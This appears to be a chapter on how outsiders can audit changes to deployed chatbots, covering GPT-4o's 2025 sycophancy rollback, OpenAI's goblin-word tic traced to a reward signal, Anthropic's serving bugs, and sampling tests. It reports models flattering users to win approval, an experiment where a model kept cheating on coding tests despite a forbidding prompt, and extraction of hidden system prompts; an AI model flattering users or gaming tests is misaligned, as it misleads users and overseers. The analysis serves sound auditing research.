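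The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply.

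Changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores an honest reply 3 points above a flattering one. The thumbs reward favors the flattering reply by 2 points, and a second change does the same. Either change alone leaves the honest reply 1 point ahead, so training still pushes toward honesty, though less strongly. When both are added, the flattering reply leads by 1 point and training pushes toward flattery. The real changes may not have added up this simply, and OpenAI has not published how much each signal counted.

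### Why the tests passed

OpenAI tested the update before launch, and most of the results were good. Its offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. No deployment test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it and some OpenAI researchers were working on related problems.

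The A/B test had a different weakness. It compared versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of feedback that training had just rewarded. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well in such a test whether its replies are better or only more flattering. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*) that the winning candidate, known internally as HH, also made users more likely to return each day.

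Some expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but accounts differ on how specific their concerns were. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because its numbers were good, and later called that the wrong decision.

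In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring already in place had detected an increase in content flags.

### The prompt patch and the rollback

OpenAI began the GPT-4o rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. It monitored early use over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday it started restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. Replies that an outsider saved during that week therefore came from several different systems.

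| Dates in 2025 | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | March version | Old |
| April 25 to late April 27 | April version | Old, as far as outsiders know |
| Late April 27 until the rollback | April version | Patched |
| After the rollback, from April 29 | March version | OpenAI did not specify |

Saturday's replies and those of early Monday came from the same weights under two different prompts. As with xAI's repair of Grok 4, a drop in flattery after the patch would not have shown that the old prompt was the cause. To learn what had started the flattery, the auditor would have needed to compare Saturday's replies with replies from before April 24. Comparing Saturday's replies with those of Wednesday, April 30, would have shown the combined effect of the patch and the rollback, but not how much each contributed. The public change log was little help because OpenAI listed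 the update and its reversal there but not the prompt patch between them.

Many people blamed the prompt, with some reason. When Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced the first fix, he wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) got copies of both prompts from a user known for extracting hidden prompts and published a comparison. The earlier prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe". Its replacement told the model to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison at first wrote that the earlier prompt had caused the sycophancy. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" phrase was not the cause, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer.

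If the extracted texts were accurate, the comparison showed what OpenAI had changed on Sunday night and gave a good hint of what the company thought was wrong. It could not identify the cause, because it compared the prompts before and after the patch, not those before and after the update. An instruction already present in March cannot by itself explain a change that began in late April, but it could have contributed if the new weights made the model follow it more strongly than the old ones had.

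Outsiders could have tested part of this with a component swap. OpenAI had made the March version available in its API, so anyone could have run it with each of the two prompts and counted the flattering replies. A low rate with both would have shown that the "vibe" line was not enough to cause the problem. Outsiders could not test the other half of the swap, because the April version was available only in ChatGPT, as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported at launch. They could use those weights only with OpenAI's own prompt, and not at all after the rollback. They would also have had to control for memory, which OpenAI says made the flattery worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

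### From the weights to the reward

OpenAI claims that the April weights caused the flattery and that particular changes in training made the weights prone to it. The first claim is fairly well supported, because the timing fits, the suspect prompt line apparently predated the April weights, and OpenAI judged that the patch was not enough and that it had to restore the earlier weights.

The earlier weights were already sycophantic, however. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version, known as GG, among them. OpenAI restored GG anyway to keep the gains in mathematics, science and coding that had come with it. The April training can therefore explain only part of the flattery, and an auditor who treated the restored version as normal would underestimate how much the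 chatbot had changed since the start of the year.

The second claim is weaker, and OpenAI presents it cautiously, calling its account an "early assessment" and writing that each of the changes "may have played a part". OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had mentioned only one cause, too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a similar but simpler finding, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. These accounts are compatible, but they all come from people at OpenAI describing the company's own records, and none includes an experiment.

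In an ablation of the training, OpenAI would train the update again without the thumbs reward, measure the flattery, and then do the same for each of the other changes. Because OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, it may already have had models with one change each, and could have run a new sycophancy test on them with little extra work. If only the combined model flattered more than the March version, that would support OpenAI's theory that the changes caused the sycophancy together.

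### Where the goblins were

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the second case, for which OpenAI published much more evidence. The investigation began in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI decided to count the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. These percentages don't show how common the words were, and OpenAI did not find the level alarming at the time.

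The habit became noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user called pants2 quoted ChatGPT warning that something "turns into legal goblins fast". Others guessed that the words were a watermark, or that the model was using them as a compact metaphor for messy systems.

OpenAI now split its traffic by personality. ChatGPT let users choose a style for its replies, and the choice changed the system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" style described the model as a playful and wise mentor and told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy replies were 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the difference in rates:

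(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, then, Nerdy replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies. OpenAI took this as evidence that a general internet fashion was not the cause, since a fashion should have affected all the styles more evenly.

Splitting traffic shows where a behavior is concentrated, but not why. The instruction to be playful might lead any model to mention goblins, training might have linked the word to this particular prompt, or people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's chart that help narrow this down. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default style, and they fell under Efficient and Professional. Unless OpenAI rewrote the Nerdy prompt between the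 two models, its wording cannot explain a fortyfold increase, and it is hard to believe that questions about fantasy games grew that much.

### The reward audit

Because the habit had grown from one release to the next, OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to search outputs from reinforcement learning. For each task, OpenAI compared the scores of outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of those that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

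Comparing outputs for the same task is a good precaution because an easy or whimsical task might otherwise raise both the score and the number of goblins. The 76.2% figure is harder to interpret because OpenAI does not report how many datasets there were. If the words made no difference, roughly half the datasets would lean each way. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. If the datasets are independent, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided in the same direction about once in 75 attempts. With more datasets, chance becomes a much less likely explanation.

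Another possible explanation, besides chance, is that the reward responded to the style of these outputs rather than to the word "goblin". Outputs with goblins in them are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. An investigator could test this by replacing "little goblin" with "small bug" in finished replies and scoring both versions. OpenAI reports no such test. The distinction matters little for OpenAI's practical purpose, because training would make goblins more common either way.

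### Mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt

The audit explained the goblins in Nerdy replies but not the third of all mentions that came from other replies. OpenAI therefore tracked the mention rate over the course of training, both in samples generated with the Nerdy prompt and in samples generated without it. Write *g*(*s*, *t*) for the rate with system prompt *s* after *t* steps of training. Two differences can then be separated:

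prompt effect = *g*(Nerdy, *t*) − *g*(other, *t*)

training effect = *g*(other, *t*) − *g*(other, 0)

The prompt effect compares two prompts on the same weights, and the training effect compares two sets of weights under the same prompt. During training, the goblin rate rose both with and without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion. If playful instructions alone had produced the goblins, both rates would have stayed flat, with the Nerdy rate higher throughout. If training had taught the habit only as a response to the Nerdy prompt, only the Nerdy rate would have risen. A prompt cannot cause a rise in samples that do not contain it, so training must have changed the weights in a way that also affected responses without the Nerdy prompt.

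This result does not show that the Nerdy reward caused the rise elsewhere, because another reward or new training data might have raised both rates. OpenAI's evidence is that the two rates rose closely together and that no other signal stood out in the audit. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would test the explanation directly.

The figures from live traffic also fit less neatly than those from training, since the default style's 64% rise is far smaller than the Nerdy style's fortyfold increase. This may be because default replies already contained some legitimate mentions of goblins, in answers about games or folklore, so extra mentions made a smaller relative difference. The two sets of figures also cover different periods and different mixtures of questions, and OpenAI does not reconcile them.

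### How reused outputs carried the habit forward

OpenAI uses some of the text its models generate during reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning. After the Nerdy reward made goblins more common in that text, some of the examples mentioned them too, and a model trained on those examples learned to use the word without the reward. The model then mentioned goblins more often, and those mentions could enter the next set of examples. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

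The order of events supports this explanation. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used the creature words less. GPT-5.5 never had that personality in ChatGPT, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even with the Nerdy replies left out. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Removing the prompt ended the replies in which goblins were most concentrated, but by then the habit was in GPT-5.5's training data.

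OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Neither step could help GPT-5.5, so in Codex the company used a prompt instead, as it had with GPT-4o. The instruction, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), begins "Never talk about goblins" and allows exceptions only when a creature is clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, so any user can compare the model's behavior with and without it.

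### Checking the goblin account from outside

Users discovered the Codex instruction shortly before OpenAI explained it, and some tried to find the cause themselves. Arena, a site where people compare models, published a plot of creature words in the replies of successive GPT models and noted that it hadn't instructed the models to avoid those words. The plot was useful evidence because the models were running on another company's site, so ChatGPT's personality prompts couldn't have produced the words.

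The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reported a more controlled test but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The test queried five GPT models through the API, ten times per question, both without a system prompt and with the Codex prompt. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When asked for a favorite word beginning with *g* and ending in *n*, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten without a system prompt, but GPT-5.5 never did. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced almost no mentions of goblins from any model. The post treated these results as evidence against a training cause and leaned toward the idea that coding personas sometimes lead the models to mention goblins. A later note in the post links to OpenAI's explanation and concedes that another commentator, who had blamed a quirk of training, was right.

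The test correctly held the prompt fixed and varied the model, but its questions were poorly suited to finding the habit. The model tended to slip creatures into metaphors, and a one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor. Ten samples were also too few for the open question. If a habit appears in 1% of replies, ten replies have about a 90% chance of not including it, and an auditor needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

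Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested this mechanism on small open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They generated replies with a prompt that required mentions of goblins, then fine-tuned models on those replies under a different system prompt. After fine-tuning under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of its replies under that prompt and in 39% under others. This resembles OpenAI's account of reused outputs, and it shows that training on such outputs can spread a habit to other prompts.

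Direct spread from a persona was much weaker. With three other training prompts, the goblin rate averaged 63.8% under the prompt used in training and 0.4% elsewhere. Even with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap between the two rates was 62 points. So a habit learned under a distinctive persona does not automatically spread to other prompts.

The model's training history changed this. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it again under a persona. The first stage alone brought the rate of goblin mentions outside the persona prompt to 46.4%, and the persona training added about 22 points, bringing it to 68.0%. In a model without the first stage, persona training added less than half a point. If GPT-5.5 or its predecessors had already picked up the word from reused examples, later personality training could have spread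 it in the same way. These goblin experiments used examples, not rewards, but in a separate experiment with rewards, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests under one prompt cheated just as often under a prompt that forbade it.

This work makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but does not confirm it for GPT-5. To confirm it, an independent auditor would need the scored outputs from reinforcement learning, the fine-tuning data, and ideally a second training run without the Nerdy reward. Access to both checkpoints would not be enough, because comparing their internal features might reveal a tendency to mention goblins but not the reward that produced it.

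## Claude's faulty answers in August 2025 and changes in sampling and serving

A chatbot can get worse even if nobody changes its weights or its instructions. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain about poor answers. Willison (2025) noted in *9th September 2025* that some accused the company of deliberately saving money on running its models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) blamed three separate bugs in the serving stack and denied that the company ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

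### Three overlapping bugs

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own apps and API or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, so Anthropic has to check every change to the serving software on all three.

The first bug began on August 5, when some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window (the most text a model can read at once) of one million tokens. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, sent many more ordinary requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic did not explain why these servers gave worse answers to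 short requests.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups usually went there too. Some users therefore got long runs of bad replies while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, during this period had at least one message misrouted. An auditor who asks a hundred questions in one conversation may reach only one server. A hundred separate conversations give a much better sample, but if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, there is still a 45% chance that none of those conversations reaches a wrong server.

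The second bug began on August 25 with a configuration error on the TPU servers. The error occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The third bug came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed at almost the same time. The new code exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into chip instructions.

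| Bug | Models affected | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix began September 4 | 0.8%, then up to 16% | Worse replies |
| Corrupted probabilities | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25–28 | Not published | Foreign characters, broken code |
| | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not published | The same |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5 | August 25 or 26 to September 4 | Not published | Likely tokens dropped |
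| | Opus 3, perhaps Sonnet 4 | Until September 12 for Opus 3 | Not published | The same |

Public notices issued during the investigation were less complete than the postmortem. On September 9, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the misrouting as resolved and gave September 4 as its last day. According to the postmortem, the fix only began rolling out on September 4 and did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until September 16. An auditor who used replies from September 10 as a sample of the repaired system might have included some misrouted ones.

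### From probabilities to a chosen token

The compiler fault affected how the software samples tokens. The model first gives each token *i* a raw score *u*ᵢ, known as its logit. (ContextCite uses the same word for the log odds of a whole reply.) The software converts these scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax, which includes the temperature *T*:

*p*ᵢ(*T*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/*T*)

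At *T* = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature favors the more likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more equal. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

Suppose a model can continue a text with one of three tokens, A, B and C, whose probabilities at temperature *T* = 1 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Sampling at another temperature raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5 the power is 2, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

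Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* tokens with the largest logits and rescales their probabilities. With *k* = 2, the probabilities in the example become 0.67 for A, 0.33 for B and zero for C. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Unlike top-k, it keeps more tokens when the probability is spread across many of them and fewer when it is concentrated on a few.

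The order of these steps matters. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a scheme that divides the logits by the temperature, removes all but the top *k* tokens, and then applies the softmax. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, so it doesn't affect which ones top-k keeps. But it can affect which ones top-p keeps, so an operator can remove tokens by changing only the temperature. With *p* = 0.7, both A and B are kept at *T* = 1, but at *T* = 0.5 A's probability alone exceeds the threshold, so B is removed.

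### The compiler fault

Anthropic says Claude typically uses top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. Applying the threshold requires ranking the tokens, which takes time because the model is spread over many chips. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate version of top-k that could make mistakes about the least likely tokens, where a mistake should hardly matter.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model computed its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and the most probable token could be dropped. The engineers added a workaround.

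In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem, and removed the workaround because it seemed no longer necessary. The workaround had also been hiding a different fault, in the compiler, which made the approximate top-k operation return completely wrong results at certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and with certain model configurations. Neither the rewrite nor the compiler fault would have caused the failures alone, so this is another case of components interacting.

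The fault was hard to pin down because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually isolated the fault in a short program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor, and sent the program to the engineers responsible for Google's compiler. It also switched to exact top-k after finding that it was no longer too slow to use.

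This is strong evidence that the fault existed, but the evidence that it affected each model varies in strength. Anthropic observed the fault in Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, Anthropic relied on a match between the fault and users' reports. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution.

An ordinary change to the temperature, *k* or *p* could not have had this effect, because the most likely token stays the most likely at any setting. The compiler fault could remove that token, which in the example would leave B with a probability of 0.75 and C with 0.25.

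### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Before a full release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some outputs by hand, and deploys the change to a small group. These checks did not reveal the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If the model produces a wrong token during a calculation and then corrects itself, a benchmark that scores only the final answer still counts it as correct.

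Averaging over all requests would also have hidden the misrouting when few requests were affected. As an invented example, suppose Sonnet 4 normally gets 80% of a benchmark right, but only 40% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to notice on a 500-question benchmark with a standard error of about 1.8 points. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 6.4 points. The benchmark would probably detect that, but only if its requests passed through the same load balancer as everyone else's. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and gave the routing error as an example of what they should catch.

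The user reports were confusing because each bug had different symptoms and occurred at a different rate on each platform. When complaints surged on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change to load balancing, which had seemed routine.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the engineers further, because they limit how and when staff can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. When nobody can reproduce a fault on demand, the best evidence is the conversation in which it occurred, and the engineers often could not examine it. Anthropic therefore asked users to keep reporting bad replies, and credited detailed reports with helping it isolate the bugs. Such reports show that a fault exists but, like the screenshots of Grok, do not reliably show how common it is.

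InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of single pieces of code). He noted that Anthropic's published test for the compiler fault only printed its outputs, and that the company's remedies relied mostly on more evaluations. His criticism is a good one, because comparing approximate top-k with an exact sort would test the faulty operation directly, whereas a benchmark detects the fault only when it makes a final answer wrong. But the comparison would have had to include the batch sizes at which the operation failed.

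Customers could also have sent the same questions to Sonnet 4 through Bedrock and through Anthropic's API, with the same settings and no system prompt. The second and third bugs did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, and misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock. If Thai characters appeared only in the replies from Anthropic's API, the most likely cause would be the serving stack. This component swap needs only black-box access, but it relies on Anthropic's assurance that both services run the same weights.

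### A test for a change in temperature

Without a second platform for comparison, an auditor has to look for the cause in the outputs themselves. A change in temperature leaves a distinctive pattern. Dividing the probability of one token by that of another cancels the denominator of the softmax, and taking the logarithm leaves

ln[*p*ᵢ(*T*)/*p*ⱼ(*T*)] = (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)/*T*

The logits depend on the model and the preceding text, and the temperature only divides them. If the operator changes only the temperature, from *T*₀ to *T*₁, the log ratio of every pair of token probabilities is multiplied by *T*₀/*T*₁, so halving the temperature doubles every log ratio.

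| | A | B | C | ln(A/B) | ln(B/C) | ln(A/C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| *T* = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 3.58 |
| *T* = 1 with *k* = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.69 | none | none |
| New prompt or weights (invented) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 1.95 |

Top-k removes C but leaves the ratio between A and B unchanged. A new prompt or new weights generally raise some logits and lower others. In the last row, the log ratio of A to B is multiplied by 1.8 and that of B to C by 0.6, which no single temperature can do.

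An auditor can run the test by asking a question with a one-word answer many times before and after the suspected change and counting how often each answer appears. Two possible answers are too few, because a temperature change could explain almost any shift in a single ratio. Three answers give two independent ratios, and more questions make the test stricter because the same temperature change has to fit all of them.

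More replies make the result more precise. If *n*ᵢ and *n*ⱼ are the counts for two answers, the standard error of their log ratio is about √(1/*n*ᵢ + 1/*n*ⱼ), so the rarer answer contributes more of the error. With 1,000 replies at each temperature, the auditor in the example would estimate the factor as 2.0 ± 0.2 from A and B and as 2.0 ± 0.3 from B and C. With 100 replies, C would appear only about twice at the lower temperature, and the second estimate would be almost worthless. Even if C never appeared, that would not prove that the operator had introduced top-k, because at *T* = 0.5 the auditor needs about 140 replies for a 95% chance of seeing C at least once.

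The test works only for tokens that follow exactly the same text. In a longer reply, the softmax has a different denominator at every step, so the log ratio of two whole replies does not scale neatly. Models that reason before answering cause a similar problem, because their visible answers follow many different hidden chains of thought and the observed frequencies are averages over all of them. Top-p can also disrupt the pattern, because changing the temperature can change which tokens it removes.

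A positive result also has more than one possible explanation. Fine-tuning that doubled every logit would be indistinguishable from halving the temperature. Training is very unlikely to do this exactly, but it can make a model more confident in general, which may look much the same as a lower temperature when there are few samples.

The compiler fault would probably have misled an auditor who relied on this test. If the fault removed A in 10% of requests, the overall frequencies in the example would be 0.54, 0.345 and 0.115. The ratio of B to C would stay at 3, while A would become less frequent relative to both. The auditor would correctly rule out a change in temperature, but could easily conclude that Anthropic had released new weights that made A slightly less likely.

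### Estimating the settings from outputs

In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023), Naseh, Krishna and colleagues identified the sampling method almost perfectly and estimated its settings, at a cost of $0.80 to $40 depending on the version of GPT-3. They needed the model's own probabilities for at least the top two tokens, and they tested sampling methods they had set up themselves, not those of a deployed product.

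Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated *k* from outputs alone in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*. They used prompts with many almost equally likely continuations, such as a request for randomly chosen nouns, and collected the first word of each reply. If only 40 different words appear however often the prompt is repeated, *k* is probably 40. They repeated two prompts until both gave the same estimate and every word seen had appeared at least twice for each prompt. On 100 test systems for each of four models, with *k* between 1 and 500, the average error was between 0.9 and 2.3.

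Two prompts also help tell top-k from top-p. Top-k allows the same number of words for both, but top-p allows more words for the prompt with more plausible continuations. Estimating *p* requires a known distribution. In the example above, if A and B appear but C never does, *p* must be greater than 0.6 and no greater than 0.9. Ippolito and colleagues applied this reasoning to ChatGPT, using GPT-3 to approximate the unknown distribution. Their estimates of *p* from four prompts ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 and averaged 0.81, but they could not check these values. Some of the replies came from the December 2022 release and others from the January 2023 release, so the average may combine two versions.

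When they repeatedly asked ChatGPT to roll a twenty-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. Top-p sampling could explain this, but so could a model that avoids certain numbers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) makes the second explanation more credible. It tested models on drawing random numbers while varying the temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time, and no setting produced a uniform distribution. An auditor who sees a number disappear between two versions therefore can't assume that the operator changed the sampling settings, because fine-tuning may have changed how likely the model is to give that number.

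A newer method estimates temperature from ordinary text. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, takes the logits that a model gives at each step of a text and finds the temperature at which the tokens actually in the text are the most probable. At this estimate, written *T̂*, the observed logits have the same sum as the logits the model would be expected to choose:

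Σ *u*(observed token) = Σ E[*u* | *T̂*]

The sums run over all the tokens in the text. For most of the models he tested, the estimate was close to the true temperature when the same model wrote the text and supplied the logits. The estimate failed at low temperatures, where different settings produce the same text, and drifted at high ones for reasons he could not explain.

Outsiders usually have no logits for a closed model, so they would have to use another model's to estimate its temperature. This worked reasonably well within and between the Qwen, Llama and Granite families, but for some other pairs the estimate was almost unrelated to the true temperature. Some estimates were consistently too high, which Mikhaylovskiy attributed to the narrower distributions of fine-tuned models. This is a serious problem for comparing versions, since new weights could change the estimate even if the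 operator had not changed the temperature. An insider can avoid it by scoring each version's replies with that version's own checkpoint.

Detecting a change in sampling settings is easier than estimating their values. In a case study with two small open models, the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected departures from a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 1 more reliably than two older tests. However, it also reacts when a provider substitutes another model, as do tests that use log probabilities to detect any kind of change.

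A provider may ignore a request for a particular temperature. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports experiments in which the requested temperature was 0.5 for every model. The documentation for one of them, Kimi K2.5, lists its temperature as fixed, and the service that relayed the requests did not report which value it had applied.

### Identical requests at temperature zero

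Identical requests often get different replies even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds many numbers to compute each logit, so rounding can shift a logit slightly and change which of two tokens with nearly equal logits ranks higher.

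The order of addition changes because servers group requests from different users into batches, which vary in size. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can add up all the numbers for one request. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order. The reply a user gets therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines showed that a common explanation, that the cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used program for running models, has a second source of variation in the cache where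 it keeps earlier computations for reuse.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City". After Thinking Machines replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new code was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds even with an improved version of the code.

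A single changed reply at temperature zero is therefore no evidence that a provider has changed anything. Even the frequencies of different replies may shift between a quiet night and a busy afternoon, so an auditor should collect both samples at similar times of day. There is no reason to expect rounding to make answers worse at busy times, but the compiler fault might have done so, because it occurred only at certain batch sizes, which depend on load. Users who thought Claude gave worse answers at busy times could have been right for a while, though Anthropic had not intended this.

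Ordinary rounding can reverse the order of two tokens only when they are almost tied, but the compiler fault could remove a token that was far ahead. To help tell the two apart, an auditor could choose questions that the model answers with near certainty, such as what the capital of France is, and ask each one thousands of times at temperature zero. Variation in the phrasing of a long reply would be normal, but even a few wrong capitals would be a reason to inspect the serving stack.

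## Three overlapping changes in Claude Code in spring 2026

In early March 2026, half a year after the serving bugs, users began complaining about Claude again, reporting that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. A programmer gives Claude Code a task, and it reads files, edits them and runs commands, calling the model again after each step. Much of the harness runs on the programmer's computer, where it assembles each request and sends it to Anthropic's API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem dated April 23, traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code. According to the company, the API and the servers that run the models were unaffected.

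| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 (later for some users) | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Less intelligent work |
| Caching bug that dropped earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| Word limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | Worse code |

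### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort is a setting that affects how many tokens the model uses on a request, including reasoning, visible text, and tool calls. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as a behavioral signal, not a strict budget. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude almost always reasons before answering at high effort, but may skip this for simple questions at medium effort. Claude also makes fewer tool calls at lower effort, so it may read fewer files before editing one.

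Anthropic lowered the default effort level because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. Anthropic announced the change in a notice in the product, and most users kept the new default. But in a discussion started by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, under the account bcherny, one user wrote that he learned of the change only after the quality "nosedived" and that he lost about a day of work. Anthropic restored the old default after complaints and called the change the wrong tradeoff.

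### How the caching bug worked

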